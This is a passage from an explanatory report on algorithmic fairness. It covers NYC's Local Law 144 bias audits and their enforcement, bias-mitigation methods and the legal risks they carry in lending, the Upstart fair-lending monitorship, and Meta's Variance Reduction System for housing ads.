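For example, suppose the tool selected 45 of a group's 100 known applicants and the comparison group's rate is 50%, so the published impact ratio is 0.9. Suppose there are also 50 unknown applicants. If they all belong to the first group, its selection rate could be as low as 30% (45/150) if none were selected, or as high as 63.3% (95/150) if all were. Its impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. At the top of that range, the first group would have the highest selection rate, and the comparison group's ratio would be 0.79 (50/63.3). Either group's ratio could thus be below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the published ratio is 0.9.

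The range is widest for small groups. In the city's worked example for selection tools, the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, but it could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84 depending on the demographics of the 250 applicants for whom they are unknown.

Among the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under these assumptions. This is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example above, if only 10 of the 50 unknown applicants belonged to the group, the ratio would be between 0.82 and 1.0, and the tool would pass either way. But people who don't state their race may well differ from those who do, so the milder assumption could also be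 wrong.

Auditors could narrow the range without asking anyone for more information, because the employer already knows whether the tool selected each applicant of unknown race. If the audit disclosed that the tool had selected 20 of these 50 applicants, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.6 to 0.69 and the highest would fall from 1.27 to 1.08. Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected.

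### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection normally deals with matters such as unfair trading and workers' rights. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said that the department had received few complaints and would take an "education-first approach".

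In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had a formal workbook for these reviews but hadn't used it, and hadn't consulted the city's technology office about potential violations.

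Timko and Schmidt give a more detailed account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They remain potential violations because the department declined to investigate all of them.

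The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying, especially since applicants rarely know which tool an employer used or whether the law covers it.

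The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve how it handles complaints, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the technology office. But it would not study why there were so few complaints, or set up a process to look for violations that nobody had complained about.

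The 32 companies the department examined came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. If the department examines only those companies and otherwise waits for complaints, it will rarely investigate an employer that published no audit. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and seldom used it.

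Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026 under a new mayor. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess their compliance. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's bigger budget, larger staff and new research division, and recommends that companies list their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

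More staff and a tougher commissioner make penalties under Local Law 144 more likely, but they don't show that any employer has paid one. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed the main developments in workplace AI law, and the only one they included from New York City was still the Comptroller's audit. Meanwhile, the city council has ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

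### What the public record is good for

Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and most of what is known about its faults comes from documents that the law made public. Without it, an auditor could have tested a tool on random numbers and nobody outside the company would have found out. Gerchick and colleagues have turned the audits into a public dataset, with code for adding new ones. Anyone with enough patience can read these audits, whereas the data for the pymetrics study were available only with a company's cooperation.

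The faults are also specific enough for other lawmakers to avoid. They can define the comparison group in the formula, set a minimum standard for test data, and pair the deadline for the audit with one for the data. Those changes are fairly easy. The employer's discretion over scope is harder to fix, because a law that covered every tool with any influence on hiring would reach very many employers, and a narrower one would need somebody to check how much weight recruiters really give to a score.

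The record is much less useful for judging whether hiring in New York has become fairer. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor. If the average published ratio rose next year, the tools might have improved, or the employers with the worst ratios might have decided that the law didn't apply to them and stopped publishing.

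## Changing a model to meet the rule

An employer whose audit finds a low impact ratio can stop using the tool or try to change it. *Mitigation* is the engineering term for a change that reduces a measured disparity. Engineers can change the data the model learns from, the way it learns, or what happens to its scores afterwards. The choice affects which applicants gain and lose, and how much legal risk the employer takes in the United States.

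### Three methods at one bank

Suppose a bank has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups. Its model sorts people by the best evidence in their file:

| Best evidence in the file | Group A repaid | Group B repaid | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit record | 45 of 50 | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Owns a home | 14 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Pays rent on time | 7 of 10 | 13 of 20 | 67% |
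| Pays phone bills on time | 3 of 5 | 15 of 25 | 60% |
| None of these | 6 of 15 | 7 of 25 | 33% |

The bank now has 200 new applicants with the same mix of files, and enough money for 100 loans. It lends to everyone with a long credit record and to every homeowner. That gives 70 loans to group A and 30 to group B, an impact ratio of 0.43. If people repay at the same rates as before, 16 of the 100 borrowers will default.

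*Reweighting* changes the training data:

1. Count the past borrowers in each combination of group $g$ and outcome $y$.
2. Give each record the weight $P(g)P(y)/P(g,y)$, which is the share of records the combination would have if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by its real share.
3. Train the usual model on the weighted records.

In the bank's data, 75 people in group A repaid. If group and outcome were unrelated, 67.5 would have, so each of them gets a weight of 67.5/75, or 0.9. Group A's defaulters get 1.3. In group B, people who repaid get 1.125 and defaulters get 0.81. The weighted repayment rate falls to 66.7% for homeowners and rises to 68.6% for people who pay rent on time, so the bank lends to these renters instead of the homeowners. Amsterdam used reweighting on a model for screening welfare applications.

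A *fairness penalty* changes what the training process tries to achieve:

1. Choose a measure of disparity, such as the gap in selection rates.
2. Choose a number $\lambda$, the price of each percentage point of that gap.
3. Search for the model with the lowest total of defaults plus $\lambda$ times the gap.

If $\lambda$ is below 0.05, the bank keeps lending to homeowners. Between 0.05 and 0.2 it switches to renters, and above 0.2 it switches to people who pay their phone bills on time. If the bank replaced $\lambda$ with a hard constraint, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8, the search would select the phone-bill payers.

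*Separate cut-offs* leave the model alone and change how the bank uses its scores:

1. Rank the applicants in each group by their original score.
2. Set a cut-off for each group that gives both groups the same selection rate.

Group A's cut-off would be 80%, which only people with a long credit record reach. Group B's would be 65%, which its homeowners and renters also reach.

| | Loans to group A | Loans to group B | Impact ratio | Expected defaults |
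|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 30 | 0.43 | 16 |
| Reweighting | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 17 |
| Constraint (ratio of at least 0.8) | 55 | 45 | 0.82 | 19 |
| Separate cut-offs | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 17 |

Reweighting takes loans from 30 homeowners and gives them to 30 renters. Ten of those homeowners belong to group B, which the change was supposed to help, and ten of the renters belong to group A. Separate cut-offs for each group avoid this because they use group membership instead of a proxy for it. Twenty homeowners in group A lose their loans, twenty renters in group B gain them, and the bank reaches equal selection rates with only one extra default. But the bank now refuses homeowners from group A while lending to homeowners from group B with the same score.

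The online lender Upstart uses a more elaborate penalty called adversarial debiasing. While one model learns to predict credit risk, a second is trained to infer applicants' protected characteristics from those predictions, and the first is penalised when the second succeeds. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* explains that the company first tried removing variables, which reduced accuracy and did little to improve fairness. It now trains its main model for accuracy alone and uses adversarial debiasing to train a separate model that adjusts the predictions. Upstart describes the gain in fairness as significant and the loss of accuracy as minimal, but gives no figures for either.

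### When a correction is itself discrimination

The original model in the example has a disparate impact that the bank would have to justify. Separate cut-offs would remove it, but they are disparate treatment on almost any reading, because two people with the same file get different answers based on their group.

Congress explicitly banned this kind of correction in employment. In the 1980s the US Employment Service had ranked job seekers' aptitude scores within their own racial group, so a Black applicant and a white applicant with the same raw score received different percentiles. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the practice by forbidding employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) raises the question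 of whether a machine-learning model counts as an employment-related test. The games that pymetrics gave applicants look very much like one, but a model that ranks CVs is a less obvious case.

The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* limits what an employer can do after it sees a disparity. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters written promotion exams. On the exam for lieutenants, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of about 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had passed the exams sued. The Court held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment. An employer can defend such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low ratio alone was not enough. The city also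 needed evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This seems to allow an employer to compare models before any of them has scored a real applicant. Replacing a model after it has produced a shortlist looks much more like what New Haven did.

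*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA), the 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, made the legal position less certain. Bhabha, Hartz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Race-Conscious Admissions Programs* that the decision rests on the Equal Protection Clause, which binds only government bodies. The Court applies the same standard under Title VI, the civil rights law for institutions that receive federal money. SFFA therefore doesn't directly govern a private bank's credit model, though a judge could adopt its reasoning.

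The scope of that reasoning is also unclear. The majority wrote that admissions must not "turn on" race or be "based on" it, but Kohler-Hausmann argues in *What Did SFFA Ban?* that nobody knows precisely what those phrases rule out. They clearly cover a model that adds points for race, but may or may not cover a developer who builds two models without race as an input, compares their impact ratios and picks the one with the smaller disparity.

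Even before SFFA, Ho and Xiang (2020) saw serious legal risk in many fairness methods. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, they expected courts to treat these methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", because the admissions cases had increasingly rejected formal, quantitative weights for race, whatever their purpose. Reweighting gives each training record a numerical weight that depends on the person's group, so it is open to this objection even though the finished model does not take race as an input. Ho and Xiang did not want developers to ignore race. According to Stanford HAI, they saw a possible solution in a separate line of cases on government contracting, which had long permitted explicit preferences.

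Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) argues against starting the legal analysis with affirmative action, because a designer can take race into account in many of the choices involved in building a model without discriminating against white people. Kim argues that a court should first ask whether a particular choice is discrimination, and require the heavy justification for affirmative action only if it is. After SFFA, Le, writing for the Greenlining Institute, an advocacy group, argued that the decision still allows organisations to use demographic data to test systems for bias.

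Kim's distinction helps the bank because, under the rule that prefers renters, every homeowner gets the same answer whatever their group, which is easier to defend than separate cut-offs. However, the bank adopted the rule because of its effect on the two groups, and a judge who thinks SFFA forbids acting on that motive could still object.

Many lenders keep demographic data out of model development and let only a separate compliance team see borrowers' estimated race, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. At one lender, the compliance team could tell the modellers to change a model but could not show them the analysis, so the modellers didn't know what to fix. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that estimated a model's bias but limited how often they could use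 it. One of its lawyers feared that running the tool 150 times would be a "backhanded way" of getting the demographic data.

### Serving the same purpose with less disparity

Even if a lender's model serves a legitimate business need, a plaintiff can win a disparate-impact case by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative*, another practice that serves the need about as well with less disparity. For the bank, the obvious candidate is the model that lends to renters instead of homeowners.

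Less discriminatory alternatives are common because many models can be about equally accurate overall while treating individuals and groups differently. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that one therefore exists in nearly every case where an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find it.

Most participants interviewed by Black, Bogen and colleagues said their main method was to remove one variable at a time and retrain the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the original.

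The law doesn't set that figure. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) compares the wording of the main legal sources. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the test is whether other means could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well". Guidance for bank examiners uses the phrase "approximately equally effective". Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, and one of them added that this means comparable, not identical. Relman Colfax found no agency or court that had turned any of these phrases into a number.

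Lenders have had to choose their own. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three common tolerances: a drop of one or two percentage points, any result within the original model's margin of error, and any result that still beats an older version of the system. Here is how they would apply to the bank, whose current model has 16 defaults per 100 loans:

| Tolerance | Renters instead of homeowners (17 defaults) | Phone-bill payers instead of homeowners (19 defaults) |
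|---|---|---|
| No loss at all | Reject | Reject |
| Up to two percentage points | Accept | Reject |
| Within one standard error (about 3.7 defaults) | Accept | Accept |
| Better than last year's model (20 defaults) | Accept | Accept |

The bank could defend any of these as an interpretation of "about as well", and its choice determines whether it has to change the model. Only the phone-bill model would pass the four-fifths rule, so a bank with a two-point tolerance could adopt the best alternative within that tolerance and still fail, with a ratio of 0.67.

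In practice, companies may tolerate almost no loss of accuracy. One person told Black, Bogen and colleagues that modellers would call a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure "meaningfully different". Another pointed out that the same companies let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. A company that accepts such a decline for its own convenience will find it hard to argue that it cannot accept a smaller one to reduce a disparity.

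### What a search can find

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that measured results alone cannot define a less discriminatory alternative, whatever the tolerance. Suppose a court measures accuracy on the bank's old records, where it knows who repaid, and disparity on recent applicants, where it doesn't. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly those people in the old records who repaid, and every recent applicant. This rule would have perfect accuracy and no disparity but be useless for deciding the next application. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to ask how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new people, which requires judgement about factors such as its complexity.

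Plaintiffs can also benefit from hindsight. Two models may look identical before launch, and only later data may show that the rejected one would have had less disparity. That data could improve future decisions, but it is poor evidence that the company chose badly.

A company might argue that accuracy and equal selection rates are incompatible. Laufer and colleagues calculate when that is true. Define a model's utility as the share of good applicants it approves minus the share of bad applicants it approves. If group 1 has the higher repayment rate, an equally useful model with no disparity can exist as long as the current model's utility is no higher than

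$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{n_2}{n_-}\right)(BR_1 - BR_2)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and $BR$ is a group's repayment rate. In the bank's data, 75% of group A and 60% of group B repay. A bank that knew exactly who would repay could approve all 60 good applicants in group B and 60 of the 75 in group A. It would approve 120 of the 135 good applicants and no bad ones, so $U^*$ is 0.89. The bank's real model approves 84 of the 135 good applicants and 16 of the 65 bad ones, which gives 0.38. It is nowhere near accurate enough for the conflict to be unavoidable.

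The bank can't learn from that calculation how to build the better model. Laufer and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. But if the bank has full information about the population, it can efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model. The difficulty also matters much less if the law ignores trivial improvements, though someone would again have to choose a number to define "trivial".

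Laufer and colleagues tried a simple search on census income data, retraining the same kind of model up to 100 times on random samples and picking the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. For a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the gap on new data fell by about one percentage point and utility rose slightly. For logistic regression, the gap fell by 1.7 points, but utility fell too. On a much smaller German credit dataset, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Even in the successful random forest search, the chosen model was the least discriminatory of the 100 on new data only 37% of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that.

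Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, built a search that can also show that no alternative exists. It looks for the model $f$ with the smallest disparity $\Delta(f)$ that makes almost no more mistakes than the current model $f_0$:

$$\min_f \Delta(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FNR}(f) \le \text{FNR}(f_0)+\varepsilon_1, \quad \text{FPR}(f) \le \text{FPR}(f_0)+\varepsilon_2$$

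In their version, a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. The two $\varepsilon$ terms are the tolerance, and the user has to set them. The search covers only linear models, which add up weighted facts about the applicant, so if it finds no alternative, a more complex one may still exist.

Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits on three datasets and found a model with less disparity in every audit. In 15 of them, the improvement carried over to new data. In one audit of credit data, the gap in false negative rates between people with thin and full credit files fell from 13.9 points to 3.3, and both kinds of error also fell slightly. For the random forest on the German credit data, however, they would have reported no alternative if they had set the tolerance to zero.

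The German results also illustrate Laufer and colleagues' warning about measured performance. In one audit, the original model refused 36% of the people who would have repaid, while the alternative refused none. The search had 56 variables and data on about 200 people, so much of that improvement probably came from fitting those particular records.

Researchers are also developing statistical tests for whether an alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) starts by assuming that none exists, then tests whether the data contradict that assumption. It requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups, so even the example of the bank's renters would not qualify if the extra default counted as a real loss.

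### The Upstart monitorship

One example is Upstart's dispute with the independent monitor of its lending model. Upstart uses machine learning to assess borrowers for banks and investors, and its data includes applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that borrowers who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were paying more for loans. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test its model as the independent monitor.

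The monitor found no evidence that individual variables were acting as close proxies for race or sex. It did find that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', its trigger for seeking an alternative. It then tried many combinations of variables and model settings, and reported two candidates in detail:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
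| Effect on Black applicants' impact ratio | Improved | Rose to at least 0.90 |
| Change in accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitor knew was untrue. Upstart would earn more in fees under either candidate, while the lenders and investors who supply the money would bear the direct losses. The public report leaves out the existing model's error score, so outsiders can't tell how large 4.8 points is relative to that score.

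To set a tolerance, the monitor estimated how much the existing model's average error would vary between samples. Upstart tests a model by splitting its data into parts, training on all but one and measuring the error on the part left out. With five parts, the average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor proposed that Upstart accept any less discriminatory model whose average error was within that range, because Upstart had accepted the same uncertainty when it launched its own model. Model 2 qualified, but Model 4 did not.

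Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison. Upstart tests both models on the same parts of the data and looks at the differences between their errors. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average is 500 with a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative's average of 505. Upstart would reject the alternative because its error is higher on every part.

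Upstart's method is better for detecting whether one model is less accurate, but the monitor was asking whether the difference is large enough to matter. A small difference can be statistically significant without affecting the business. In a separate experiment with a simplified model, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the original period was only 0.4 points worse on later ones. The monitor treated this result cautiously because it had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables.

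The monitor's range is also a doubtful measure of what matters. When Upstart uses 15 parts instead of five, the range shrinks from about 10 points to about 5, although a wrong prediction still costs the same. Model 2 fits within either range, so the number of parts didn't affect the monitor's preferred candidate, but it could change the result in another case. A tolerance based on lost profit would avoid this problem, though someone would still have to decide how much profit a lender must give up.

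The two sides never agreed. Upstart argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, since investors can take their money elsewhere. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), replies that the original model will nearly always score best on the measure it was built to optimise. The monitor warned that even an elaborate testing programme could become "window-dressing" if an alternative has to match that score exactly. It acknowledged that both approaches might survive in court.

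Upstart and the monitor also differed over when to use Upstart's new technique, adversarial debiasing. Upstart agreed to search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio fell below 0.90, but for cost reasons it generally planned to use the technique only below 0.80. The monitor wanted it used throughout, although it had not checked Upstart's claims about how well the technique worked.

The monitor never formally recommended Model 2, because Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished analysing the old one. Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations the monitor did make. When the monitoring ended, Upstart, the monitor and the two advocacy groups jointly asked regulators to clarify when a lender should adopt an alternative model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has since removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, as Black, Bogen and colleagues note,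 so it is unlikely to give lenders a numerical threshold soon.

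## A numeric fairness target in Meta's housing advertisements

Unlike Upstart and its monitor, Meta and the US Justice Department agreed on several numeric fairness targets, in a January 2023 settlement over housing advertisements. This is probably the best example of a fixed fairness rule in a large live product, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built a system to meet the targets and an outside reviewer found that it met them.

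In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans from seeing their ads. The Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a charge in 2019 that, according to Claims Journal (2022), led to the U.S. Department of Justice's lawsuit against Meta in June 2022. The Justice Department alleged that Meta had designed algorithms that relied on users' protected characteristics (disparate treatment) and affected groups differently (disparate impact). Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's summary of the case. It also gave up a tool that aimed housing ads at people who resembled an advertiser's customers, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

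### How an auction skews an audience

Whenever Meta has space for an ad on someone's screen, it runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

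The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants.

Suppose a landlord bids $2 per click on an ad with a quality score worth 1 cent. Meta predicts a 3% chance of a click from one man and a 2% chance from one woman, so the ad is worth 7 cents for him and 5 cents for her. If the best rival ad is worth 6 cents for both, he sees the apartment and she doesn't. Over thousands of similar auctions, a small difference in predicted clicks can produce an audience made up mostly of men, even though the landlord aimed the ad at both sexes. Even when the predictions are equal, the landlord will lose more auctions for women if clothing shops bid more to reach them.

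Even when advertisers can't target by sex, people's interests and activity can still affect which groups see an ad, as Meta (2023) acknowledged when it launched VRS.

### What the system compares

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they built VRS at Meta. It compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Call this audience $E$, and let $I_u$ be the number of ad impressions (showings of any ad) that user $u$ received in that time. The eligible ratio for group $g$ is

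$$e_g = \frac{\sum_{u \in E \cap g} I_u}{\sum_{u \in E} I_u}$$

The delivery ratio $d_g$ is the share of the ad's own impressions that went to the group. The settlement limits the distance between the two, which it calls *variance*, although this isn't the variance used in statistics:

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

The variance is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for each group's share of impressions to match its eligible ratio. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex and men receive 60% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. Meta calculates it once for men and women, and once for Black, Hispanic, white and other users.

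Like equal selection rates, the measure can be calculated without knowing who would have rented the apartment. Timmaraju and colleagues chose the eligible audience as the baseline because Meta's ranking algorithm doesn't determine it, and because it allows for the advertiser's legitimate choices, such as which city to advertise in.

However, the baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads. If 100 eligible men saw 30 ads each last month and 100 eligible women saw 10 each, the men's eligible ratio is 75%. A housing ad could then deliver three-quarters of its impressions to men and have zero variance.

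Measuring the gap in percentage points is also lenient when a group is small. Suppose Black users have an eligible ratio of 10%, and their whole share of an ad's impressions goes to white users. The variance is 10%, which meets the settlement's looser threshold, although no Black user has seen the ad.

### Changing bids while the ad runs

VRS corrects an imbalance during the campaign:

1. It collects an ad's impressions in batches and counts the groups in each batch. Users state their own sex, and Meta estimates race with BISG, the name-and-address method that US lenders use.
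2. It adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy, which makes it hard to work out any individual's race from the totals.
3. It compares the running totals with the eligible ratios to find which groups have received too few impressions.
4. In later auctions, a model judges whether showing the ad to a particular user would reduce the imbalance, and the system multiplies the bid accordingly.

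In the landlord's case, a multiplier of 1.5 for the woman would raise the ad's value from 5 cents to 7, enough to win the auction. A multiplier of 0.5 for the man would lower the ad's value from 7 cents to 4, and it would lose. Meta uses fixed multipliers based on past auctions. The higher multiplier brings a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and the lower one sends it to the bottom about 85% of the time.

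The model receives a numerical summary of the user's behaviour and the direction of the ad's current imbalance, but not the user's sex or race. During training, it received a higher score for a batch of impressions when more of them went to under-served groups, and it learned from these scores which kinds of user to favour. This can work only if the summaries carry some information about sex and race, so Meta is using proxies for these traits to reduce a disparity.

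In a two-week live test, Timmaraju and colleagues found that raising and lowering bids cut the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. When the system could only raise bids, the reductions were 54% and 30%. Simulations of raising and lowering bids had produced larger reductions, 92% and 68%, partly because the simulator didn't fully reproduce the live auction.

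### The targets and the official results

The June 2022 settlement left the two sides to agree on numeric targets later, and it would have expired at the end of the year if they had failed to do so. After a short extension, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the court a schedule of targets on 9 January 2023, the same day Meta launched VRS.

Each target specifies what share of housing ads must have a variance below a threshold. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the department accepted as reviewer, checked the results every four months. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the targets and the results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) were:

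| | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met slightly lower targets for all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. Ads with fewer impressions are exempt, which makes sense because their results are mostly noise. If each impression is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, an ad with 50 impressions will exceed the 5% threshold by chance almost half the time. With 300 impressions this happens about 7% of the time, and with 1,000 about 0.1%.

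Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly on every target. But Guidehouse started from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match mainly shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to provide any information needed for verification, and a court could settle disputes. In practice, Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse had no direct access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads.

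Guidehouse also tested the method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to the probability at which BISG assigns someone to a racial group. Meta had set this at 50%, which Guidehouse accepted as standard practice. Some impressions were missing from the calculation, for example because Meta didn't know the user's sex or because few people lived in the user's area. Guidehouse estimated that the problems it found in Meta's real data could have changed the results by less than the margin by which Meta had passed.

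### An outside test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running 36 pairs of ads as ordinary advertisers. The two ads in each pair were identical except that one carried Meta's "housing" label, which turns VRS on. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions.

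The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and sex, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. For the tests on race, the researchers therefore chose only Black people in some regions and only white people in others, and used the regions to work out the racial split of the people who saw each ad.

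Without VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests even without VRS, so VRS had less to correct.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the VRS ads, which was 42% Black. This is slightly circular, since VRS ads tend to be close to their own average. But about 43% of the accounts that Meta matched to the uploaded lists belonged to Black people, which supports the estimate.

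With VRS on, however, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of the six tests with the hair product ad, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared. These were small, one-day campaigns in one state, and the two copies of each ad went to different people, so the figures could differ for a large landlord who advertises for months.

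The researchers also tried splitting the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with a separate campaign for each. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than VRS did. This suggests that the higher cost comes from Meta's design rather than from the target itself. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, though, so Meta would have to split the budget. Giving each race its own budget would also look more like the separate cut-offs that create legal risk for lenders.

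Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads in 2023, without binding targets. In a smaller test, the hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black with no label, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with a job or credit label. VRS therefore had a much weaker effect under the job and credit labels than under the housing label, where Meta had binding targets.

### What Meta could do and still comply

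Imana and colleagues object that variance under the settlement is calculated from impressions instead of people. If the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. They recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

The targets also allow what the researchers call *levelling down*, which means reducing a disparity by making the better-off group worse off. If an ad gets 600 impressions among men and 400 among women, Meta can remove the variance by cutting the men's impressions to 400 without increasing the women's. Requiring that total impressions not fall would rule this out.

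Each ad counts equally towards the targets, whether it has 2,000 impressions or two million. The final target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% threshold. Imana and colleagues calculated that, among about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% had received 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore, in theory, meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There's no evidence that it did, and the official results were slightly better for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. But results could still have been worse for the very largest ads, which are only a small share of those ads.

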